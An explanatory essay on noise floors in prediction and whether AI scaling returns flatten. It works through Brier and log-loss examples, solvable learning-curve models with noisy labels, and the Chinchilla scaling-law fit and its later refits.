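# Do returns to more compute and data flatten when the outcome is partly random?

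## What it means for prediction to have a noise floor

Many outcomes are partly random, so even the best forecaster will sometimes be wrong about whether it will rain next Tuesday or which team will win a match. Researchers disagree about what this means for AI systems that learn to predict from examples. Some expect accuracy to level off soon, however much computing power (compute) and data developers add. Others point to experiments in which prediction error keeps falling along a regular curve as compute and data grow, even where part of the error can never be removed.

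In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accept that future AI systems may process information far better than people do. But they argue that the further ahead anyone looks, the more the outcome depends on things nobody can foresee, until an elaborate model does no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be much better as an engineer than as a chief executive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of political forecasting in *AI as normal technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* leans the other way, giving odds of about 70 to 30 that AI forecasters will end up far ahead of the best human forecasters.

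### Loss, floor and excess

A loss measures how bad a prediction was, usually averaged over many cases. For yes-or-no events, a common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Another is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For quantities such as height or sales, researchers often report R², the share of the variance in the outcome that the predictions account for, relative to always guessing the average. Lower is better for the Brier score and log loss, and higher is better for R².

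The inputs are everything the predictor may know when it predicts. The noise floor, or irreducible error, is the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach from those inputs. Whatever a real predictor loses beyond that is its excess loss:

expected loss = noise floor + excess loss

If the true probability given the inputs is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term is the floor, because it doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is the excess. For log loss, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the matching identity: the floor is the entropy of the outcome given the inputs, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. As *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, even an omniscient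 predictor has a log loss above zero when the outcome is partly random. R² has a ceiling instead of a floor, so if the best possible predictor leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, no R² can exceed 0.6.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or compute grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used the form

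L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

where x is the resource, L∞ and x₀ are fitted constants, and α is the exponent. They read L∞ as an estimate of the noise floor and the other term as the excess loss. Each tenfold increase in x multiplies the excess by 10^(−α), so a larger exponent means faster progress.

### An event with a 70% chance

Suppose that, given the inputs, an event has a true probability of 70%. The expected scores for four forecasts are:

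| Forecast | Brier score | Excess | Log loss (nats) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.639 | 0.028 |

If the true probability is 70%, moving a forecast from 50% to 60% improves the expected Brier score by 0.03, but moving it from 60% to 70% improves it by only 0.01. The gain shrinks because the score's excess over the noise floor is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, so halving that distance removes three quarters of the excess.

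The gains would shrink even without randomness. If the event were certain, five ten-point steps from 50% to 100% would lower the score by 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. Randomness adds a constant 0.21 to the score, which makes the progress hard to see. The step from 60% to 70% removes all the remaining excess but less than 5% of the total score. That step may still be worth having. In a betting market where a contract paying $1 if the event happens sells for 60 cents, a trader who knows the right probability makes an average of 10 cents on every 60 staked.

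### The floor depends on the inputs

Now suppose the 70% covers two equally common kinds of case, distinguished by a fact nobody has recorded. In one kind the event happens 90% of the time, and in the other 50%. A predictor given that fact can forecast 90% or 50% as appropriate, which lowers the floor on the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The log-loss floor falls from 0.611 to 0.509 nats, although nothing about the event itself has changed.

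Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance and epistemic when it comes from ignorance, and they commonly treat only the epistemic kind as reducible. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), Hüllermeier and Waegeman caution against treating the distinction as absolute. In their example, two groups of points overlap when plotted by one feature but separate completely when a second is added, so the apparent randomness came from a missing measurement.

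More cases and more measurements per case therefore have different effects. According to *JUCAL* (2026), extra training cases reduce the error of learning but leave the aleatoric part unchanged, while extra measurements, or features, reduce the aleatoric part on average but can make learning harder because there is more to fit. A particular new fact can still increase uncertainty. If a home looks almost certain not to sell, learning that it is a Park Avenue penthouse may move the chance of a sale towards even. Text shows the general pattern. The entropy of the next word-piece falls as the predictor sees more of the preceding ones, according to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026).

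Some of what people call noise is chance in the world, and some comes from facts that nobody measured. In *Irreducible Detail*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson describes the noise term in scientific models as a stand-in for whatever our theories cannot yet predict, though he also lists fields such as thermodynamics where theory implies that limits will last. Nobody can tell the two kinds of noise apart from a record of outcomes alone. In the example, someone who saw only that the event happened seven times in ten could not tell that measuring the missing facts would remove 0.04 of the 0.21.

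Many other facts fall in between: they can be measured in principle, but the effort required rises steeply. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, according to a figure quoted in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. Predicting ten more collisions would therefore require knowing the starting position about ten million times more precisely. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that quantum uncertainty eventually makes the required precision impossible.

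### Flattening and stalling

In the example above, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, which is 0.04 above the noise floor. Someone who saw only the unchanging score might mistake it for the floor.

Flattening means that total loss hardly falls any more because little excess loss is left. A stall means that excess loss stops falling although much of it remains, for instance because the method is too weak or the data do not contain what the predictor needs to learn. More compute or data of the same kind sometimes fixes a stall, but often does not. A system that learns a city's temperature from a thermometer that reads two degrees high will still be two degrees out after a million readings, though a single reading from an accurate thermometer would reveal the error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) puts such cases in a separate class of ignorance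 that only a change in the source of the data can remove.

Curve-fitting does not reliably distinguish a noise floor from a plateau with another cause. Henighan and colleagues trained models on computer-generated mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones. Their fitted loss curves had a constant of 0.28 nats per character as model size grew and 0.14 as compute grew. Yet each problem has one correct answer, so the true noise floor is zero. The difference between the training and test problems better explains the remaining loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar result for networks that compress and rebuild another network's internal signals. A large enough network of this kind can rebuild the signals perfectly, so its developers expected no constant, but the curves fitted markedly worse without one.

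Getting the constant wrong also distorts the rest of the fit. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving the constant out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two for one family of text models.

### The argument from noise

The case for expecting AI predictors to level off has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The outcome has a noise floor well above zero.
2. Present predictors are close to it.
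3. More compute and data cannot lower it.
4. So returns to more compute and data flatten.

Premise 3 is true by definition if "data" means more past cases with the same inputs, but false if it includes new measurements of each case, which is how the floor fell from 0.21 to 0.17 above. People who use the argument don't always say which they mean. Premise 1 is also partly true by definition, because every prediction problem has a floor, though it may be zero. Whether the floor is well above zero for a given outcome is an empirical question, and few would deny that it is for elections or football. Astral Codex Ten grants that even the best possible forecaster could not be right about everything.

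That leaves premise 2, which is wholly empirical and matters most to the argument. Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. If unpredictability alone made planning useless, human planning would be useless too, and people plainly do manage to plan.

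Testing premise 2 requires an estimate of the floor, and often the only estimate comes from extrapolating the curve whose endpoint is in dispute. For text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best public model it used reached 0.638, so about 7% of that model's loss would be above the floor. Another approach is to train several versions of a network and measure how much they disagree, on the theory that disagreement reflects what they have yet to learn. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, mainly with image classifiers. Disagreement generally fell as a power of the number of training images and was typically not negligible even with the full datasets. But their estimate of the irreducible part also fell in various experiments. The true floor is constant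 for a fixed set of test images, so the method does not cleanly separate irreducible uncertainty from what the networks have yet to learn.

### The reply from scaling laws

Those who expect continued gains can accept that the floor exists and that total loss will flatten. They point to the excess loss, the part above the floor, which Henighan and colleagues found follows a power law even when it is a tiny part of the total. For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, they put the floor at 602 nats per image. By their formula, one petaflop-day of compute (a quadrillion calculations a second, for a day) leaves an excess of about 4 nats. Ten times the compute then cuts excess loss by 35% but total loss by only a quarter of one percent, which looks like a flat line on an ordinary graph.

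Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute or data yields a smaller absolute gain than the last, with or without noise. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* therefore suggests reserving the phrase "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known scaling laws predict.

One explanation for the power law is that data contain a few common patterns and a very long tail of rare ones. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) applies this idea to natural data in general, and *Effective Frontiers* (2026) makes it mathematical by giving the k-th most common pattern a frequency proportional to k^(−a), where a > 1. If a model has learned only the K most common patterns, its excess loss is the combined frequency of the rest, which shrinks roughly as K^(−(a − 1)). If a = 1.2, learning ten times as many patterns still leaves 63% of the excess. A task with only a handful of patterns would have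 no such tail, and its excess could disappear quickly.

The reply is strongest with the added claim that the last part of the excess loss may be the most valuable to remove. In a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen compares a language model that picks "he" or "she" at random with one that always matches the pronoun to the person. Any reader would notice the difference, but it changes the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes such as having a dead character speak are rarer and add even less to the loss. On this view, a model that has already learned spelling and grammar can only improve further by learning how people and things behave. Branwen also gives reasons for doubt. Learning such things might take more text than exists, or a model might use its capacity to memorise surface facts.

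Henighan and colleagues have experimental evidence for the claim. They took models trained to predict 32-by-32-pixel images and retrained them to name the object in a picture. Naming errors kept falling with model size, along a steady power law, even at sizes where the loss on predicting images had nearly reached its floor. They infer that much of the meaning lies in the "last few bits", though they allow that the original training may only be protecting large models from overfitting. The gains also came on a second task, which showed no sign of nearing its own floor, so a system used only to forecast one kind of event would not get this benefit.

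The same limit applies to a newer version of the reply. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks with many steps, where a single mistake ruins the whole. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the length of task that a model completes half the time is about ln(0.5)/ln(p). Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from 69 steps to 693. In the paper's experiments, models kept a running sum of numbers from a list. They became less accurate as their own errors accumulated, but larger models still lasted much longer. Gains like these require an error rate that can approach zero. If each step meant predicting an event with a true probability of 70%, the best possible predictor would be right 70% of the time, and it would get two in a row right only 49% of the time.

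## A model simple enough to solve: learning from noisy labels

Henighan and colleagues fitted their power laws to experimental results, and a fit does not explain why excess loss keeps falling when outcomes are random. But for some simple problems, mathematicians can work out the whole learning curve, which is the expected loss after n training cases. In the problems below, a predictor learns from labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases. The labels are noisy, meaning that two identical cases can have different outcomes.

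### One coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability p that the predictor does not know. After n tosses with k heads, the obvious forecast for the next toss is k/n. This forecast is right on average, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. Since the excess Brier score is (k/n − p)², its expected value is that variance:

expected excess = p(1 − p)/n

For a coin with p = 0.7, the expected scores are:

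| Tosses | Noise floor | Excess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.021 | 0.231 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.0021 | 0.2121 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.00021 | 0.21021 |

Each tenfold increase in tosses removes 90% of the remaining excess, so the exponent is 1. But going from 100 tosses to 1,000 improves the total score by less than 1%.

Log loss behaves the same way. When the forecast f is close to p, the excess is about (f − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), which averages about 1/(2n) nats whatever the value of p. The predictor must avoid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, because one surprise would then make the log loss infinite. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count prevents this.

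If the coin had two heads, the forecast k/n would be right after a single toss. Noise alone therefore causes the slow approach to the floor.

### Many coins

Most prediction problems involve many kinds of cases. Suppose there are K contexts, each with its own coin, and the predictor can learn nothing about one coin from tosses of the others. Each coin lands on its favoured side with probability 0.7, but the predictor doesn't know this number or which side each coin favours.

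If a context makes up a fraction q of all cases, the predictor sees it about nq times in n cases, and its expected excess there is about p(1 − p)/(nq). That context also makes up a fraction q of future cases, so it adds q × p(1 − p)/(nq) = p(1 − p)/n to the overall score. The frequency cancels out: the predictor knows less about a rare context, but needs the knowledge less often. Once it has met every context several times,

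expected excess ≈ K·p(1 − p)/n

With 1,000 equally common contexts and 10,000 cases, the excess is about 0.021, the same as after ten tosses of one coin.

If outcomes were certain, the predictor would make errors only in contexts missing from its training data. The chance that the next case comes from such a context is about e^(−n/K), or 0.005% in this example. Noise replaces this exponential fall with one proportional to 1/n, which is much slower but never stops.

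### Contexts that never run out

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies a predictor that faces an endless list of contexts. As in *Effective Frontiers*, the k-th most common context has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), with a > 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. In the first 20,469 words of one book, Hutter found that more than half of the different words appeared only once.

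The exponent follows in three steps:

1. After n cases, the predictor has met most contexts with a frequency above about 1/n and few of the others. Since k^(−a) is above 1/n when k is below n^(1/a), the number of contexts met, K, grows as n^(1/a).
2. Without noise, all the excess comes from contexts not yet met. Their combined frequency shrinks as K^(−(a − 1)), which is n^(−(a − 1)/a).
3. Noise adds about K·p(1 − p)/n, as with the separate coins. Because K grows as n^(1/a), this term also shrinks as n^(−(a − 1)/a).

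The two parts of the excess have the same exponent, so noise raises the learning curve by a constant factor without making it flatter on a logarithmic graph.

When a = 2, the exponent is 1/2. After 10,000 cases, the predictor has seen about 138 contexts, and the next case has about a 0.7% chance of coming from a new one. If it predicts 50% in any new context, its expected excess Brier score is about 0.0017 when outcomes are certain and 0.0023 when each coin lands on its favoured side with probability 0.7. After a million cases, both scores are a tenth as large. The predictor needs about 75% more data at every stage to make up for the noise.

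Noise caps the exponent of the learning curve at 1 and leaves smaller exponents unchanged. Without noise, the predictor makes one mistake per context, the first time that context appears. K/n is therefore its average error rate over the whole of training, and the noise term is p(1 − p) times that average. If the noise-free error falls more slowly than 1/n, its running average falls with the same exponent. The average can't fall faster than 1/n, however quickly the noise-free error falls, because the early mistakes stay in the sum.

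Hutter derives this cap for squared loss and states that it also applies to log loss, which is nearly quadratic close to the true probability. For absolute error, which grows with the distance rather than its square, the cap is 1/2. Most exponents that researchers have measured for large neural networks are below both caps.

*Effective Frontiers* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a learner must see a pattern m times instead of once to tell signal from noise, it needs about m times as much data to get equally far down the list, but the exponent stays the same.

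Both models leave out generalisation. Hutter's predictor memorises each context and learns nothing about one context from another. He admits that this makes it an unrealistic model of deep learning.

### Kernel regression

Kernel ridge regression generalises. It predicts with a weighted sum of infinitely many fixed features, such as waves of increasing frequency, and each training example carries information about many of the weights at once. A penalty on large weights, called regularisation, limits how closely the method fits the noise in the training labels.

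Researchers had published two conflicting sets of exponents for this method. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) traced the conflict to noise. The older results assumed noisy labels, while the newer ones, in which error falls faster, assumed exact labels. If the exponent without noise is s, the best exponent with noise is s/(1 + s).

A rough argument gives the same formula. Suppose the method has learned the weights of the J most important features, and the rest leave an excess of J^(−s). From n exact labels it can learn about n weights, so the excess falls as n^(−s). If the labels have noise variance σ², each estimated weight adds an error of about σ²/n, and J of them add about Jσ²/n. Estimating n weights would then leave an error of about σ², however large n became. The best choice of J makes the error from noise roughly equal to the error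 from the unlearned features, so J grows as n^(1/(1 + s)) and the excess falls as n^(−s/(1 + s)).

If s = 1, noise lowers the exponent from 1 to 1/2. Starting from 1,000 examples, halving the excess takes a total of 2,000 examples without noise and 4,000 with it. Cutting the excess to a tenth takes 10,000 without noise and 100,000 with it. For any s, noise doubles the factor by which the data must grow to halve the excess.

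With a small amount of noise, the error curve follows the noise-free exponent until the error from noise catches up with the error from unlearned features, and then falls at the slower rate. With s = 1 and a noise variance one ten-thousandth that of the signal, this happens at roughly 10,000 examples. Cui and colleagues point out that with very little noise, the slower regime might appear only after an astronomical number of examples.

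They also tested the theory on real data with artificial noise added to the labels. The tasks were telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, telling T-shirts from coats, and predicting the temperature at which materials become superconducting. For the digits, with one choice of features, the theory predicts that noise lowers the exponent from about 0.36 to 0.26, so each halving takes about 14 times as much data instead of 7. The noisy digit curves seemed to follow the slower rate. The clothing curves kept the noise-free rate throughout the range tested, and the two predicted rates for the superconductors were too close to distinguish. The real-data evidence for the slowdown is therefore suggestive but limited.

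### Why the two models disagree

The models disagree about what noise costs, although they agree about how fast learning goes once noise is present. For a = 2 and s = 1, the data must grow by these factors to halve the excess:

| Model | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts (a = 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Kernel regression (s = 1) | 2 | 4 |

In both models, a predictor that has learned J things has an excess of about 1/J. With noisy labels, J grows as the square root of n, so the excess shrinks as n^(−1/2) in both.

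Kernel regression and the predictor with separate contexts differ only in the noise-free cases. Kernel regression can use 10,000 exact labels to determine about 10,000 weights, because each example carries information about many weights. For the predictor with separate contexts, 10,000 cases contain only about 138 distinct contexts, because the common ones recur. Those repeats add no information when outcomes are certain, but they average out the noise when outcomes are noisy, so the predictor then loses little compared with kernel regression.

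Noise therefore slows learning most when, with exact labels, the learner would learn something new from nearly every example. It adds little delay when most examples repeat familiar patterns, because the learner already has to wait for rare ones.

### When there is only so much to learn

Both models assume there are infinitely many things to learn. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, asked what happens when the number is finite. Their data have M underlying features, whose variance falls as a power of their rank. A linear model with N features of its own learns from T examples with noisy labels. The researchers measure its loss against exact test labels, so the noise floor is zero and all the loss is excess.

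While the training set and the model are both much smaller than M, the loss follows a power law. If the model is large compared with the training set, the loss falls as T^(−α), where α depends on how quickly the features shrink in importance. Once N and T both exceed M, no new features remain, and the only error left comes from noise. When T is much larger than M, this error is close to σ²M/(2T), where the factor of 2 comes from the paper's definition of loss. Apart from that factor, this is the formula for K coins, with M in place of K and σ² in place of p(1 − p).

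Maloney and colleagues note that the change from the earlier power law to a 1/T law could help or hurt, depending on α. If α = 0.5, halving the loss takes four times the data before the change and twice the data after it. If α = 2, it takes about 1.4 times the data before and twice the data after. Even when the change helps, noise never improves the result compared with learning from exact labels, because with exact labels the loss in this model drops to zero when the number of examples reaches M.

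The 1/T law also requires the errors in different labels to be independent. If the errors share a cause, like those from the thermometer that reads two degrees high, more examples do not average them away. The researchers say it is not obvious that this assumption suits models trained to generate text.

They derived exact formulas only for the case without regularisation, and used fitted formulas when they tuned the regularisation strength. Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solved the model for any regularisation strength. With exact labels, swapping the number of model features with the number of examples leaves the expected loss unchanged. Label noise adds a separate term to the loss that changes under this swap, so model size and dataset size are no longer interchangeable.

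### Wrong labels

In the coin examples, the noise is in the outcome itself. Records can also be wrong, as when a clerk enters "no" for an event that happened. Such errors in the training data do not change the noise floor for predicting the real outcome, but they make each record less informative.

Suppose each yes-or-no label has an independent probability η of being flipped. An event with true probability p then appears in the records with probability η + (1 − 2η)p. A predictor that knows η can recover p by subtracting η from the recorded frequency and dividing by 1 − 2η. The division magnifies any error in the recorded frequency, and it magnifies the squared error by 1/(1 − 2η)². Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, give the corresponding rule for classification: D labels are worth about as much as

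D(1 − 2η)²

correct ones. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a million are worth about 250,000. At η = 0.5, they are worth nothing. The rule describes how the amount of data needed grows, and exact figures vary with the problem. For the coin with p = 0.7, wrong labels at a rate of 25% raise the excess from 0.21/n to 0.96/n, a factor of about 4.6. The extra comes from the recorded frequency moving closer to one half, where its variance is greatest.

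Because the rule multiplies the sample by a constant, the learner needs more data to reach any given excess, but the exponent of the curve stays the same.

Subramanyam and colleagues also deliberately damaged real training data. They trained small language models on between 100 million and 10 billion word-pieces of web text. In up to half the samples, they replaced half the word-pieces with random ones. In a second set of experiments, they trained models to translate English into German and blanked out half the word-pieces in the damaged samples. One formula, with the same data exponent at every level of damage, fit the results of each task well.

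The researchers conclude that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than the share of undamaged samples. But the exponent they cite describes the loss, and it has to be divided by the data exponent to describe the amount of data. After that conversion, a web-text dataset with half its samples damaged was as useful as a clean one about half its size, as if the damaged samples had been thrown away. An equally damaged translation dataset was as useful as a clean one about 60% of its size.

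This penalty is much smaller than the one for flipped labels, where flipping a quarter of the labels removes three quarters of the data's value. One likely reason is that scrambled text is easier to recognize as damaged than a flipped yes-or-no label, which looks like any other label. The experiments kept model size fixed within each task, so they do not show how noisy data should change the split of a compute budget between a larger model and more training.

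### When noise does cause a stall

In all these models, noise adds a constant to the total loss or slows learning, but does not by itself stop the excess loss from falling. The excess loss stops falling when the learning method does not properly account for the noise.

The simplest case is flipped labels. If an event's true probability is 70% and a quarter of the labels are wrong, the event appears in 60% of the records. A predictor that treats every label as correct converges to 60%, and its excess Brier score stays at 0.01 however many records are added. If the error rate were known, the estimate could be corrected to 70% without any new data.

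If the penalty on large weights is too weak, kernel regression fits the noise in its training labels so closely that its excess error levels off at about the size of the noise variance. Cui and colleagues saw this when they set the penalty to zero in experiments on images of handwritten digits and clothing. On some of the clothing curves, the excess error fell at the noise-free rate before levelling off. The theory predicts that it would have kept falling with the best penalty for each sample size.

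The training procedure can also add noise. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) analyses a method that uses one random example per step and moves every weight up or down by a fixed amount, the learning rate. The method is a simplified stand-in for Adam, the optimiser behind most large language models. The labels in the paper's model are exact, but each example only roughly indicates which way to move each weight. Because the steps do not get smaller as the predictions improve, the weights keep jittering around their best values, and extra steps at the same learning rate do not remove the resulting error.

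Ordinary stochastic gradient descent avoids this problem when labels are exact, because its steps shrink along with the prediction errors. With noisy labels, the errors on individual examples never reach zero, so by the same reasoning stochastic gradient descent would also stall at a fixed learning rate.

Kim and colleagues then worked out how best to use a fixed compute budget by choosing the model size, number of steps and learning rate together. If larger models use a lower learning rate, the loss keeps falling as a power of compute. When noise from the random choice of examples limits ordinary gradient descent, the fixed-step method sometimes has a larger exponent. Reducing the learning rate towards the end of training can increase that exponent further.

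## Predicting the next word of a text

In the solvable models above, the mathematician sets the noise floor. Text has one too, but researchers can only estimate it.

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. After "the capital of France is", the next word is almost certainly "Paris". After "She opened the door and saw", it could be "a", "the", "her" or one of dozens of others, and even someone who knew the writer well would have to spread the probability among them. The noise floor is this remaining uncertainty averaged over a large body of text.

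More context lowers part of the floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* calls this part resolvable and the rest subjective. For example, a reader of the earlier messages in an email thread might be able to tell which client the next sentence will name, but may not be able to tell whether the writer will call a problem "big" or "large".

### From Shannon to Chinchilla

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the floor in an experiment published in 1951. He had people guess a passage of English letter by letter and counted their guesses. When they could see the 100 preceding letters, their results implied an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter (a bit is about 0.69 nats).

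In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained neural networks on datasets of increasing size for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification. In all four, error fell as a power of the amount of data, and they expected each curve to level off at an irreducible error. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar power laws relating the loss of language models to their size, data and compute. Their formula, which Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) reproduce in *Ambiguous Fits*, has no constant term, so with unlimited resources the loss would go to zero. Henighan and colleagues added a constant for the irreducible loss later that year.

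The best-known estimate comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Then they fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, which they describe as the entropy of natural text. The other two terms are the excess loss from having a model of limited size and from training it on limited data.

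Hoffmann's team mainly wanted to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large but had been trained on far less text. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a standard test collection.

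Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kaplan's team using one training schedule for every run and reading off losses partway through, which made smaller amounts of text look less useful than they are. *Effective Frontiers* instead argues that each recipe is correct when a different resource is scarce. In a direct comparison at a single compute budget of 10^21 calculations, a model of the size Hoffmann's team recommended beat one of the size Kaplan's team recommended.

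### Working through the formula

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

in nats per token. For a model of Chinchilla's size, and for one with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, it gives:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
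| Excess from limited size | 0.0835 | 0.0382 |
| Excess from limited data | 0.1632 | 0.0856 |
| Total loss | 1.9367 | 1.8138 |

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the larger model needs 100 times as much. The extra compute removes half of the excess loss but only 6% of the total, because the floor accounts for 87% of Chinchilla's loss. A loss of L nats means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. The extra compute reduces that number from 6.9 to 6.1, and no model could get below 5.4.

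Both exponents are well below 1, so progress is slow. The solvable models showed that slow progress can have causes other than noise in the outcomes.

### A floor that nobody has measured

The figure of 1.69 is an extrapolation. It is the loss that the fitted curve approaches as the model and the training text become infinitely large, and the largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. A measured loss can only put an upper limit on the lowest possible loss.

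Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the fit. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the points in a published chart. Their fit of the same formula was

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with a standard error of 0.03 on the floor. They identified two faults in the earlier fit. The published exponents were rounded enough to distort the predictions, and the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, which Hoffmann's team confirmed.

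The two formulas nearly agree for small models. The table compares their predictions for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, using Hoffmann's constants before rounding:

| Parameters | Tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.106 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 |
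| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.806 | 1.886 |

At a billion parameters, the losses predicted by the original formula and the refit differ by only about 0.001, but the excess above the floor is 0.84 under the original and 0.71 under the refit. At Chinchilla's size, the refit gives an excess of 0.157, which is 36% less than the 0.247 from the published constants and 31% less than the 0.227 from the unrounded ones. For the largest model in the table, the original formula predicts a loss below the refitted floor, so training such a model on the same kind of text would be a good test of which fit is closer.

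The refit has better support for now. It implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, while the formula from Hoffmann's team implies about 70. The refit's figure matches how the team trained Chinchilla and what they found with two other methods.

Later papers re-examined the same experiments. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently extracted 115 points from the original chart. It confirmed that parameters and text should grow together, but found a confidence interval on the relevant exponent more than forty times as wide as the published one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recalculated the models' sizes and got lower numbers than the published ones, for instance 152 million parameters instead of 163 million. For the smaller models, the differences are mostly between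 5% and 7%. If the percentage were the same for every model, correcting the sizes would change the constant A but not the floor.

Some uncertainty would remain even with better curve-fitting, because over a limited range, a high floor with a steep curve above it looks much like a low floor with a shallow curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu's team reconstructed, and looked for every curve that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard method. They extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

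Part of that spread arose because the standard method failed to find the best curve. But on artificial data, two curves still differed by a factor of 75 even though both had fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible.

### Floors for other texts, and newer formulas

Different texts have different floors. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to Hoffmann's runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and got a floor of about 1.87 nats per token. With the fitted constants, a model of Chinchilla's size would have an excess of about 0.16, close to the figure from Besiroglu's refit.

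More recently, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* estimated a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for a collection of recent text. A byte is roughly one English letter, so this figure is not comparable with the per-token ones. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334. If the fitted floor is right, a better model could remove only about 5% of that loss. However, the floor could be lower, because the measured loss shows only that it is no higher than 0.334.

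The lowest achievable loss is easier to estimate when the model sees only a few preceding tokens, because short sequences recur often enough for it to learn them thoroughly. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* compared several kinds of network at each context length. As training text increased, their losses converged on the same curve, which suggests that the limit comes from the text rather than from any one network design. The limit is harder to estimate for long contexts, since most long passages occur only once.

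Some comparisons hold even when the floor is uncertain. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compared two designs for models that handle both pictures and text. The researchers repeated the fit with a range of assumed floors, and the same design had the larger exponent on the combined task every time.

Newer formulas can also extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas. When the researchers fitted the new formula and Hoffmann's to a restricted set of runs and predicted the losses of much larger runs, the new formula's error was about a sixth of Hoffmann's. With the full set of runs, the two errors were almost equal. The excess still shrinks steadily as resources grow, but the fitted numbers depend on the formula and the runs used.

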